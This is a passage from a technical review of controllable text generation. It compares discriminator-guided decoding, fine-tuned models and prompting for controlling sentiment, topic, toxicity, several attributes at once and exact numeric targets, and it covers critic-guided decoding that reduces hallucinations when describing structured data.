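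Many of the texts that the detector wrongly flagged as toxic mentioned minorities. The model trained on the most heavily filtered data still produced some texts with high toxicity scores, and 30 per cent of these contained the word "gay". Further steering against the same detector might therefore remove mentions of gay people without making the text less toxic.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested GPT-2 with PPLM, GeDi, further training on harmless text, and selection among ten finished texts. They measured how well the detoxified models predicted harmless tweets, using perplexity (lower is better). PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English without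 steering, and almost 400 times with strong GeDi steering.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations of tweets in the two dialects. They preferred GeDi's text to plain GPT-2's for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in the other dialect. All the other methods also produced off-topic text more often with African-American English prompts.

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the training labels. Annotators who do not know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities. The bias also appeared with further training, which uses no discriminator, so the separation between the discriminator and the generator does not explain it. Training a discriminator on the generator's own text would not help if the labels contained the same errors.

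Welbl and colleagues found similar losses for African-American English and for text about women and minority ethnic groups, but they tested models trained on filtered data, not PPLM. Their raters saw little change in general quality after any of the remedies, with differences of at most 4 per cent in grammar and 1 per cent in comprehensibility.

A model can lose a whole subject with little change in average measures of quality. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, the average loss per token rises by at most −ln ε / n, where n is the number of tokens in each text. A filter that rejected half of all 100-token texts, including every text about actresses, would raise perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

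### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Lorandi and Belz compared 12 systems using the same prompts and judges. Their September 2023 literature search found 44 suitable papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten came with both code and trained models. They dropped two of these and added two popular baselines and two prompted models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B.

Each system continued openings from four datasets, with three random seeds. The datasets contained 5,000 neutral web openings, 1,571 story openings, 625 captions and the 35 short prompts from the PPLM experiments. The averages are weighted by dataset size, so the web openings account for 69 per cent of the result.

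The table gives the sentiment results, with control averaged over the three classifiers. The prompted models received an instruction without examples.

| System | Intended sentiment | Perplexity | Seconds per text | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG (fine-tuned) | 92.6% | 75 | 0.35 | 50 |
| DisCup | 91.5% | 118 | 0.5 | 20 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 99 | 2.8 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 90.7% | 47 | 1.9 | 100 |
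| Falcon 40B, prompted | 79.8% | 1,911 | 1.4 | 100 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 30 | 37 | not given |
| BOLT | 63.6% | 17 | 23 | 50 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 129 | 15 | 50 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | 65 | 0.2 | 20 |

PPLM and BOLT had the lowest perplexity but often missed the intended sentiment, while GeDi and DisCup had strong control and high perplexity. A similar trade-off appears when the control strength of a single system changes. Each system ran at its developers' settings, so the table cannot show how GeDi would compare with PPLM at equal fluency. PPLM also had an advantage because its input named the desired attribute.

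It is unclear from these results whether a separate discriminator makes text worse. Prior CTG, which needs no discriminator during decoding, had slightly better control and lower perplexity than GeDi. But it used a smaller GPT-2 and generated shorter texts, so the difference could have other causes. DisCup also needs no discriminator during decoding, but its perplexity was higher than GeDi's.

The timings are also hard to compare. GeDi took nearly six times as long per text as DisCup, but its texts were allowed to be five times as long. If every text reached its length limit, both systems took about 0.03 seconds per token. The prompted models ran on different hardware, and Llama 2 needed 138 gigabytes of memory, compared with 9 for GeDi. PPLM and BOLT were slow even allowing for these differences.

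Shin and colleagues made a fairer comparison, at matched grammar scores. On their small dialogue model, Director, which builds its classifier into the language model, produced the intended emotion only slightly more often than FUDGE. The gap was much larger for dialogue acts, at 71 per cent for Director and 41 per cent for FUDGE. DASC, which also has a built-in classifier, reached only 43 per cent, so sharing the model's features does not guarantee better control.

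### Chance-level results and the original claims

Lorandi and Belz's result for DExperts probably comes from a fault in their run. On the neutral web openings, DExperts produced the intended sentiment 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95.4 per cent in the original experiment. They asked for positive and negative text equally often, so a system that ignored the request would score 50 per cent.

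Their appendix lists a control strength of 0 for DExperts, which leaves plain GPT-2, whereas Liu and colleagues had used 3.2. Zhang and Song measured strong control with DExperts, which also makes it unlikely that the method itself failed.

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with those in the original papers, and five of theirs were lower. The correlation between the new and original scores was only 0.31, which they present as a sign that published claims may misrepresent what systems can do. That low correlation depends heavily on the DExperts result. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.74, although only seven pairs remain.

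BOLT fell from 80 to 65 per cent for sentiment, and Prior CTG fell from 99.7 to 91.6 per cent. CAT-PAW improved from 52 to 65 per cent for sentiment and from 49 to 77 per cent for topic.

Lorandi and Belz (2024) had earlier reproduced Prior CTG's original score in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*. They reran the system on the same 35 prompts with its developers' code and judge and obtained 99.3 per cent, so the change of judges may explain part of the later drop. They also found that the original paper named the wrong toxicity detector. The published script used another, trained on the same collection of comments as the system under test.

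### Topics, keywords and two attributes at once

For topic control, Prior CTG and GeDi led with 84 per cent, followed by PPLM with 72 and CAT-PAW with 62. Prior CTG and GeDi learned their topics from the same news collection as all three judges. PPLM and CAT-PAW had a matching setting for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for every system, so their averages probably leave out the harder topics.

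BOLT's success rate on the keyword test depends heavily on how success is defined. It included at least one of four required words in 99 per cent of its texts, but all four in only 27 per cent. C BART, a fine-tuned system that inserts and replaces words in a draft, included all four every time. BOLT took almost five minutes per text.

When a text must have a given sentiment and topic, researchers usually average the two success rates. The average can hide failures, because a system that always gets one attribute right and never the other scores 50 per cent. Lorandi and Belz also counted the texts that had both attributes.

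| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Prior CTG and PPLM were nearly equal, and each failed to express both requested attributes in almost half of its texts. The rate of success on both attributes was close to the product of the separate rates. For Prior CTG, the product was 55 per cent (0.855 × 0.649) and the observed rate was 54 per cent. However, adding a second attribute lowered the separate rates. Prior CTG's topic score fell from 84 per cent when it controlled topic alone to 65 per cent, and PPLM's sentiment score fell from 74 to 60 per cent. Prior CTG uses no separate discriminator during decoding, so such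 a discriminator cannot be the only cause of the difficulty in controlling two attributes.

Multi CTG, another fine-tuned system, scored exactly at chance, which with two sentiments and four topics is 50 per cent for sentiment, 25 per cent for topic and 12.5 per cent for the two together. In the 2024 rerun it had reached about 85 per cent for both sentiment and topic while also avoiding toxicity, so its later score probably reflects a failed run too.

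### Steering compared with prompting

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform prompted general-purpose models. Their figures support this for topics, where Llama 2 reached only 56 per cent. But for sentiment, Llama 2 came within two percentage points of the best system and had lower perplexity than Prior CTG, DisCup or GeDi.

The prompts may have put the general-purpose models at a disadvantage. The topic instruction named a category such as "World" without explaining what it covered in the news collection. Adding two examples lowered Llama 2's sentiment score from 91 to 82 per cent and Falcon's from 80 to 66. The example of negative sentiment was a neutral sentence about the size of a sail, so it gave the models little to imitate. Both models date from 2023, so the results don't show how well models from 2026 follow such instructions. The study also had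 no human raters.

Human ratings gave a different result in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024). The tests used models with about 7 billion parameters and, for most tasks, 50 prompts. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10 for control and fluency. The table shows results for the instruction-trained version of Mistral, with control before fluency in each pair.

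| Method | Avoiding toxicity | Positive sentiment | World news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.9 / 7.5 | 8.0 / 7.5 | 7.8 / 7.7 |
| Prompting without examples | 7.9 / 7.7 | 8.1 / 7.4 | 7.9 / 7.7 |
| FUDGE | 7.4 / 7.6 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 7.1 / 7.3 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.5 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 7.2 | 7.2 / 7.3 |

Prompting gave better control in all three tasks, and its text was at least as fluent. The differences are moderate, and Ashok was the only human writer, so the table does not show that prompting matches skilled writers. On a fourth task, sensational news writing, FUDGE and prompting scored almost the same.

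FUDGE and NeuroLogic both trailed prompting, even though each addressed one of the two gaps. Ashok and Póczos trained FUDGE's classifier on the generator's own samples, which reduces the distribution gap. This version of NeuroLogic has the generator complete the text after each candidate token, then scores the completed text, so its classifier never scores a fragment. The remaining weakness may come from the classifiers' labels or the search, or the instruction may simply give the model more information than a single score can.

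DExperts and Air-Decoding did no better. On the version of Mistral without instruction training, Air-Decoding scored 7.0 for positive sentiment, compared with 7.3 for unsteered greedy decoding, and had the lowest fluency of any method.

Steering can also add little to a model that already follows instructions well. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applied controlled decoding to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. With one reward model, the average reward fell as steering became stronger. With another, the best setting raised it by only 0.06, which the paper describes as indistinguishable from noise.

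Activation steering removed toxicity better than prompting did in the tests by Macocco and colleagues. Developers can also combine the two, as in *SyRuP*, which steers a prompted model towards its own system prompt.

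## Controlling several attributes or an exact value

"Fine-grained" control can mean controlling several attributes at once, such as making a reply formal, cheerful and about space travel. It can also mean setting one attribute to an exact value, such as a sentence length of twelve words or a ten-year-old's reading level. Describing a data record involves both, since the text must state many facts and get each figure right.

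### Multiplying the discriminators' scores

For two attributes *a* and *b*, Bayes' rule needs the probability that the finished text will have both:

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a, b) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a, b | x₁…xᵢ)

The last term is the chance of *a* multiplied by the chance of *b* among texts that have *a*:

P(a, b | x₁…xᵢ) = P(a | x₁…xᵢ) × P(b | x₁…xᵢ, a)

A developer with one discriminator per attribute has no estimate of P(b | x₁…xᵢ, a). The usual solution is to assume that the attributes are independent given the text so far, so that learning that the text will have *a* does not change the chance of *b*. This gives the product rule:

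P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a, b) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ) × P(b | x₁…xᵢ)

Each additional attribute adds one factor, so ten discriminators can steer toward any of 1,023 attribute combinations without further training. Yang and Klein list this as an advantage of FUDGE when the attributes are conditionally independent.

Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities can work well. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, used FUDGE to control the topic and length of news items, with four topics and three length ranges. Both attributes were right in 88 per cent of texts, compared with 57 per cent for a GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow attribute labels. On reviews with five levels of sentiment and five length ranges, FUDGE's result was only 56 per cent and the fine-tuned model's was 59. Replacing FUDGE's multi-way classifiers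 with a yes-or-no classifier for each option raised its result to 81 per cent. The multiplication stayed the same, so the original classifiers had caused much of the shortfall. The conditions favoured FUDGE, because the researchers had fine-tuned its generator and trained its classifiers on the same texts.

### When the attributes are correlated

Suppose a developer wants restaurant feedback that is both critical and polite. The generator starts with either "Honestly" or "Perhaps", each with probability 0.5. After "Honestly", it usually writes either a blunt complaint or polite praise. After "Perhaps", most of its criticism is polite, as in "Perhaps the soup could be warmer".

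| First word | Critical | Polite | Product | Really both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Perhaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Although each discriminator is exactly right about its own attribute, the product rule gives "Honestly" a probability of 0.55 instead of the correct 0.20. If the generator then continues without steering, 24 per cent of its texts will be both critical and polite, compared with 34 per cent using the correct joint probabilities and 25 per cent with no steering at all.

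Training the two discriminators on the generator's own text can't correct this error, because their estimates are already perfect. A discriminator trained to recognize polite criticism could correct it, but the developer would need a separate discriminator for every combination of attributes.

Correlation does no harm if it affects all candidates equally. The true joint probability is 0.33 times the product for "Honestly" and 1.6 times the product for "Perhaps". If the ratio were the same for both words, rescaling would remove the error. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent condition in terms of token probabilities:

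P(x | a, b) × P(x) = P(x | a) × P(x | b)

For example, a token with probability 0.01 in ordinary text, 0.03 in critical text, and 0.02 in polite text must have probability 0.06 in text that is both critical and polite.

Weng and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the attributes are independent given the *finished* text. It is usually clear whether a finished review is critical and whether it is polite, and if both probabilities are 0 or 1, their product is exact. Averaging that product over possible continuations gives the correct 0.10 for "Honestly", because a blunt complaint scores 1 × 0 and polite praise scores 0 × 1. But elsewhere in the paper, Weng and colleagues describe multiplying the two attributes' separate averages, which would bring back the stronger assumption.

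They tested the combination of political and non-toxic text on 7,500 prompts with a large GPT-2, using a separately trained classifier for each attribute.

| Steering | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Political relevance (0 to 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.17 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic only | 2.6% | 0.17 | 27.3 |
| Political only | 24.4% | 0.33 | 29.3 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.34 | 29.7 |

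The method controlled each attribute as well when steering both as when steering only one. But Weng and colleagues found no significant negative correlation between the two attributes in this dataset, so the experiment did not test the hardest case.

### Discriminators that favour different tokens

Suppose a text should be both professional and funny, and the generator assigns equal probability to "quarterly", "banana" and "meeting". The discriminator for professional tone gives "quarterly" 0.9 and "banana" 0.1, while the one for humour gives them the reverse. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.09 for each word. "Meeting" gets 0.4 from both discriminators, so its product is 0.16 and it becomes the most likely of the three, although it is neither very professional nor very funny.

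Control strengths complicate this. With strength λ₁ for professional tone and λ₂ for humour, steering multiplies the odds of "quarterly" over "banana" by 9^(λ₁ − λ₂). The two discriminators cancel out when both strengths are 3, but reducing λ₂ to 2 multiplies the odds by nine. A strength that works for one attribute alone may therefore be wrong after the developer adds a second, so the strengths need tuning together. Trying every combination of five values for each of 17 strengths would take about 763 billion runs.

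Activation steering has a similar problem. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) notes that simply combining the steering directions for several attributes often causes interference or makes text less fluent, and that each direction needs its own tuning. The paper instead trains one classifier for all the attributes and steers with the classifier's gradients.

Fine-tuned systems can also lose accuracy when they control two attributes at once, as Prior CTG did in the test by Lorandi and Belz.

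### Rare combinations

Some combinations of attributes rarely occur in labelled data. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, removed one combination at a time from the training data, where each individual attribute still appeared, and then asked for text with that combination. The table shows the average accuracy per attribute over four collections of reviews, with perplexity in brackets.

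| Method | Combinations in the training data | Withheld combination |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 59.4% (179) | 42.1% (252) |
| PPLM | 41.1% (325) | 40.6% (341) |
| CTRL, trained on labelled combinations | 78.9% (51) | 75.1% (51) |
| Llama 2, prompted with five examples | 62.6% (26) | 40.8% (24) |

In principle, withholding a combination of attributes from the training data should hardly affect FUDGE, because it can learn each attribute separately. One likely explanation for its drop in performance is that the classifiers learn misleading cues. If the training data contain no negative reviews in a male style, the style classifier may treat cheerful words as evidence of that style. When a user then asks for a negative review in a male style, the style classifier works against the sentiment classifier.

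CTRL, which learns its attributes together, lost much less. This supports the view that separate training is a weakness for unusual combinations. But prompted Llama 2, which used no discriminator, lost even more than FUDGE.

An earlier system, DASC, shares information between attributes. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, give every token one list of numbers, its attribute vector, which serves all the attributes. DASC converts the text so far into one vector for each requested attribute, averages these vectors, and compares the average with each token's vector:

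steered logit = z + α × (average of the requested attributes' vectors) · (token's vector)

Here z is the generator's logit, α is the control strength and the dot denotes the dot product. Tokens with similar attributes have similar vectors, so training on a happy reply that begins with "nice" should also raise the score of "glad". Because DASC averages the vectors, each of three attributes has a third of the influence it would have alone.

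The team trained DASC on 353,000 Chinese chat messages to control gender style, emotion and whether the reply was a question. They compared it with Director, which has a separate classifier layer for each attribute, and with a model fine-tuned on attribute labels. In the main test, the requested attributes came from the real reply, so they suited the conversation. In a second test, the team requested each of eight emotions in 100 conversations, whether or not the emotion suited the conversation.

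| Method | Correct emotion, taken from the real reply | Correct emotion, any of eight | Sensibleness in the second test (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on labels | 77.5% | 43.4% | 3.00 |
| Director | 86.7% | 61.9% | 2.27 |
| DASC | 86.1% | 65.4% | 2.82 |

DASC controlled unusual combinations of attributes best, but its replies made slightly less sense than the fine-tuned model's. Since DASC trains its classifier and generator together, the experiment is stronger evidence for token-level classifiers in general than for steering a frozen model. Even with this joint training, emotion accuracy fell by 21 percentage points in the second test.

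### Resolving conflicts by revision

*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes a complete text first and then repairs conflicts. It covers 17 attribute dimensions: six emotions, five styles, two tones and four topics. The user sets a target between 0 and 1 for each requested dimension, such as 0.9 for joy.

To write the first draft, C3TG combines the next-token probabilities Q₁, Q₂ and so on of several Llama 2 models, each fine-tuned for a type of attribute:

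P(x) ∝ Q₁(x)^w₁ × Q₂(x)^w₂ × …

The extended version of *C3TG* (2025) proves that this distribution has the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from the attribute models. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula averages the models' preferences, whereas the product rule multiplies them. If two attribute models each make one word three times as likely as another, the word remains three times as likely under C3TG. Two discriminators with the same preference would make it nine times as likely under the product rule.

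Classifiers then score the complete draft, and a language model turns the scores into instructions for rewriting it. If courage scores 0.5 against a target of 0.9, for example, the instruction asks for more courage. The system tries to reduce the energy

E = Σ αᵢ |score − target| + Σ βⱼ |score − score before rewriting|

The first sum measures how far the attributes are from their targets. The second penalizes changes to attributes that the rewrite should leave alone. The penalty weight β is larger for attributes strongly correlated with the one being changed. For instance, making a text more romantic tends to also raise its love score.

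On five-sentence stories, attribute accuracy rose from 65 per cent before revision to 74 after one round, 86 after two and 90 after three. It was 78 per cent without the penalty for unwanted changes. Li and colleagues also asked for two conflicting emotions, fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0. C3TG missed its targets by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for prompting and 0.27 for decoding with language-model arithmetic. If the same classifiers guided the rewriting and measured the result, these figures overstate C3TG's advantage.

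In C3TG, classifiers judge only complete texts, so there is no granularity gap. The experiment shows that their scores can guide revision, but provides little evidence about whether they could guide token choice. The gain also depends on a language model that follows rewriting instructions. Prompting alone reached 89 per cent accuracy on the same stories, and human judges rated its control of attributes almost as highly as C3TG's (4.73 and 4.74 out of 5).

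### Why exact values need a different score

Suppose a developer wants text at a grade 6 reading level and has a classifier that separates easy text from hard text. The classifier gives "easy" a probability of 0.99 for grade 2 text, 0.5 for grade 6 and 0.01 for grade 10. Steering towards "easy" therefore favours grade 2, and steering towards "hard" favours grade 10. Changing the steering strength does not help, because in either direction the classifier ranks one of the extremes above grade 6.

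A classifier trained to recognize text at a grade 6 reading level may give a score of 0.2 to both grade 5 and grade 7 text, so the score does not show whether the text should become harder or easier. It may also give almost 0 to both grade 2 and grade 3 text, even though grade 3 is closer to the target.

A regression model predicts the value itself. The developer can turn the prediction *v* into a score that is highest at the target *t*:

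score = exp(−(v − t)²)

If the score is exp(−(v − t)²), where v is the predicted difficulty and t is the target, then with a target of 6, predictions of 4, 5.5 and 9 score 0.02, 0.78 and 0.0001. Gradient methods can use (v − t)² as an energy to minimize. Its slope, 2(v − t), is negative when the text is too easy and positive when it is too hard, so the sign gives the direction of the correction.

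Predicting an average value for unfinished text can still produce misleading scores. Suppose the target is 12 words. After "Yes", half of the generator's replies have 2 words and half have 22. After "We", half have 11 and half have 13. Both averages are 12, so both words get a perfect regression score of 1, although no reply that starts with "Yes" is close to 12 words. The decoder should score each possible reply and then average the scores, which gives almost 0 for "Yes" and 0.37 for "We".

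To control length, the decoder can also count what it has written. In their poetry experiment, Yang and Klein gave two of the three classifiers the number of syllables remaining, starting at ten and updating it as the line grew. One of them predicted whether a sentence would end after exactly that many syllables. A yes-or-no classifier was enough because its input included the distance to the target. Zhang, Glass and He divided lengths into ranges, which also makes yes-or-no classifiers usable, but narrower ranges leave fewer training examples in each.

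### Forty numerical attributes

*LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) trains a model to follow up to 40 numerical targets, including the number of words, the number of clauses and the age at which people typically learn the words. A small network converts the targets into one vector, which LingGen adds to the marker at the beginning of the text. During training, LingGen hides a random share of the targets so that the model learns to follow any subset of them.

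Elgaar and Amiri compared LingGen with decoding-time methods, all built on the small language model OPT-350M. The decoding-time methods used a regression model that predicts all the attributes of a text. The target values came from real texts, so every combination was possible. The table shows the mean squared error for different numbers of attributes, with each attribute measured in standard deviations so that word counts and ratios are comparable. Elgaar and Amiri ran the slowest methods only with 40 attributes.

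| Method | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 12.7 |
| FUDGE-style decoding | 5.56 | 2.21 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 3.24 | 20.5 |
| BOLT | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.19 | 2.42 | 2.59 | 12.0 |
| PPLM | – | – | – | – | 5.99 | 10.7 |
| Mix and Match | – | – | – | – | 1.58 | 165.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 | 14.5 |
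| PTG (fine-tuned) | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 21.5 |
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 15.4 |

Picking a text at random would give an expected error of 2, because the target and the text each contribute a variance of 1. A text with average values for every attribute would have an error of about 1, so LingGen's control is modest by this measure. LingGen controls some attributes much better than others. It missed the requested word count by an average of 1.8 words, compared with 14 for the unsteered model and 41 for FUDGE-style decoding.

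FUDGE-style decoding was worse than no control however many attributes were controlled, although its regression model was fairly accurate on test texts, with a squared error of 0.16. The way Elgaar and Amiri converted predicted errors into scores may be partly responsible. They divided 1 by each error, then rescaled the results so that the best candidate scored 1 and the worst 0. If three candidates have predicted errors of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, their scores are 1, 0.09 and 0. The second candidate's predicted error is a tenth of the third's, but their scores are almost the same. The rescaling also exaggerates tiny differences when candidates are about equally good.

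BOLT used the same regression model and came close to LingGen when controlling one attribute, with an error of 1.24 against LingGen's 1.17. A separately trained discriminator can therefore steer a frozen model towards a single numerical target about as well as LingGen, which is a trained alternative. BOLT's error rose steadily as the number of attributes grew, and with ten or more it was higher than with no control. With 40 attributes, Mix and Match still had a lower error than no control, but its perplexity was 165.

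Training the generator does not guarantee accurate control either. MCTune, another fine-tuned system built on OPT-350M, had an average error of 11.5. PTG was more accurate than LingGen when controlling all 40 attributes but much less accurate when controlling fewer.

Elgaar and Amiri also gave LingGen random sets of 20 attributes to measure how the attributes affect one another. Specifying the number of sentences made it easier to reach the requested number of words per sentence but harder to reach the requested number of dependent clauses. Specifying the share of distinct words made the total word count harder to control, since longer texts tend to repeat more words. LingGen uses no discriminator during decoding, so these conflicts come at least partly from the attributes themselves.

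## Describing structured data with a classifier's help

The input for data-to-text generation is a structured record. In WebNLG, a common benchmark, a record holds one to seven facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. A short record in this form might be:

- Maria Novak | date of birth | 14 March 1962
- Maria Novak | place of birth | Brno
- Maria Novak | occupation | chemist

A good description would be "Maria Novak, a chemist, was born in Brno on 14 March 1962." Changing 1962 to 1926 leaves the sentence just as fluent but makes it false. Researchers use "hallucination" for a statement that the record does not support and "omission" for a fact missing from the description.

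### Why the classifier has to read the record

One sentiment classifier can serve every request because "positive" always means the same thing, but whether a description is accurate depends on the record it describes. A birth year of 1962 is right for Maria Novak and wrong for someone born in 1926, so a classifier given only the text can't tell which year is correct. Training a separate classifier for each record would require example descriptions of that record, which are what the language model is supposed to produce.

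The discriminator therefore needs the record, *d*, as a second input. If *a* now means "the text agrees with the record", Bayes' rule becomes

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, d, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, d) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ, d)

The discriminator can detect a wrong value, such as a wrong year, as soon as the generator proposes it, but it can't confirm an omission until the text ends. For example, "Maria Novak was born in Brno" may still continue with the date and her occupation. When the generator proposes ending the text, the discriminator can do little about an omission except make that ending less likely.

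### Critic-driven decoding

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, tested this approach directly. Their discriminator, the critic, reads the record and the prefix and estimates the probability that they match. The generator was a small BART model that they had fine-tuned on WebNLG and then left frozen. They trained the critic separately. Each token takes four steps:

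1. The generator reads the record and the prefix and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The critic scores the prefix with each of the five likeliest tokens attached.
3. The decoder multiplies the two probabilities, as in FUDGE, after raising the critic's score to the power λ.
4. The decoder picks the token with the highest product.

On WebNLG, λ was 0.25, which gives the critic less weight than Bayes' rule would. Suppose the generator gives "1926" a probability of 0.5 and "1962", the correct year, a probability of 0.3, while the critic scores them 0.02 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by the critic's score raised to the power 0.25 gives 0.19 and 0.29, so the decoder picks "1962". The critic's score for "1962" is 45 times as high, but with this λ it can outweigh a generator preference of at most about 2.6 to 1.

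The critic was unreliable on text only a few words long. Lango and Dušek therefore raised λ from 0.05 to 0.25 in equal steps over the first five tokens. This warm-up improved the results for almost every critic.

The human-written descriptions in WebNLG supply correct prefixes but no incorrect ones. The researchers tried five ways of making negative examples:

1. *Random words.* They replaced the last word of a correct prefix with a word from another text.
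2. *Random words and sentences.* They replaced a word or a whole sentence, and labelled every prefix from the first replaced word onwards as wrong.
3. *A general model's words.* They replaced the last word with one of the five that a language model without access to the record found likeliest.
4. *The generator's words.* They did the same with the fine-tuned generator, which sees the record.
5. *The generator's descriptions.* The generator described the record, and they labelled every prefix as wrong from the point where its text departed from the human one.

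The table shows the results on WebNLG. The NLI score comes from a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another, used here to check the text against the record. The last three columns come from five annotators, who checked the texts for 100 records without knowing which system had written each one.

| Critic's negative examples | Accuracy on synthetic examples | NLI score | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluent texts |
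|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 0.841 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Random words | 96.9% | 0.855 | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Random words and sentences | 98.4% | 0.868 | 29% | 27% | 11% |
| A general model's words | 93.1% | 0.859 | 29% | 23% | 19% |
| The generator's words | 92.0% | 0.834 | 37% | 26% | 21% |
| The generator's descriptions | 92.9% | 0.839 | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Three of the critics removed about a quarter of the major hallucinations. The random-word critic helped most with long records, lowering the rate by 20 percentage points for those with five or more facts. The gain does not depend on a weak decoding method, since the best NLI score also rose from 0.852 to 0.898 when the decoder used beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once.

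The text did not become noticeably less fluent, but the evidence for this is weak. Two annotators marked the same 60 texts, and their agreement on disfluency was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more on major hallucinations (0.68) and omissions (0.88).

### Why the generator's own text made poor training data

The critics trained on the generator's output helped least. This counts against the simplest account of the distribution gap, under which a discriminator should steer best when trained on the kind of text it scores.

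Faulty labels are a likely explanation. One record described a cruise ship 125.8 metres long. The human description began with the ship's engine, while the generator began with its length. The generator's "125.8m long" was true, but the training data labelled it as an error because it did not match the human wording. Random words are nearly always real errors, so they give the critic cleaner labels. The experiment therefore does not show how well the critic would learn from the generator's own text if the labels were correct. NADO also learns from the generator's samples, but a checker labels them by whether they have the attribute.

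A critic's accuracy on the synthetic examples was a poor predictor of its usefulness. The critic trained on a general model's words and the one trained on the generator's descriptions were almost equally accurate, at 93.1 and 92.9 per cent, but only the first raised the NLI score. The best choice of negative examples also depended on the dataset. On OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations with matching records, using random words as negative examples raised the NLI score from 0.748 to 0.796, while using a general model's words lowered it to 0.713.

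None of the five methods was designed to produce texts that stop too early, which may explain why the critics had little consistent effect on omissions.

These results show that a separate critic can correct some of a trained generator's mistakes, but they do not show that it could make an untrained generator describe records well. The generator had already been trained for the task on the same dataset, and the critic could only choose among the generator's five most likely tokens. Letting it choose among 15 changed little. With the best critics, 29 per cent of the texts still contained a major hallucination.

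### Counting missing and invented facts

In *Guided Beam Search to Improve Generalization in Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation*, Garneau and Lamontagne (2023) addressed omissions explicitly. They trained one model to predict the number of omissions in a text and another to predict the number of hallucinations. To create training examples, they paired a record with the human description of a different record. Values found only in the first record count as omissions, and those found only in the second as hallucinations.

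At each step, beam search adds a bonus to the score of every partial text:

bonus = ω(v − o) − γh

Here *v* is the number of values in the record, *o* and *h* are the predicted numbers of omissions and hallucinations, and ω and γ are weights. With both weights at 0.2 and three values in the record, a prefix with no hallucinations gains 0.2 if it covers one value and 0.6 if it covers all three.

On WebNLG, guidance raised a BART model's NLI score from 0.63 to 0.68. But the guided search also kept more partial texts than the unguided one, which may account for some of the improvement.

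The researchers were mainly interested in French-language summaries of Canadian criminal court files. They tested 45 sections of the Criminal Code that were rare in or absent from the training data. Three evaluators from a law faculty rated the texts from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 3.9 without guidance to 7.4 with it.

The published examples show that the classifiers could steer the generator to the right subject and still leave exact values, such as section numbers, wrong. For section 123, on influencing a municipal official, the unguided model described drunk driving. The guided model described the right offence but cited section 120(a), and the evaluators still gave it 8 out of 10. For section 431, on attacking the premises of an internationally protected person, the guided text cited section 268 and scored 8.33.

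The same text illustrates the difficulty with omissions. In its opening words, the predicted number of omissions stayed close to 1 for both the good continuation and the bad one. For the good one, it began to fall only when the text started describing the offence, and it reached 0 at the end. Both predictors had learned from complete descriptions, so Garneau and Lamontagne also used them to re-rank the finished texts, expecting more accurate predictions there.

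### Steering a model that has not learned the task

In *KCTS*, Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) used a more general generator, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model that follows instructions. It had to reply in a conversation using facts from a supplied passage, without specific training for the task. The passage took the place of the record, and the classifier read it together with the prefix.

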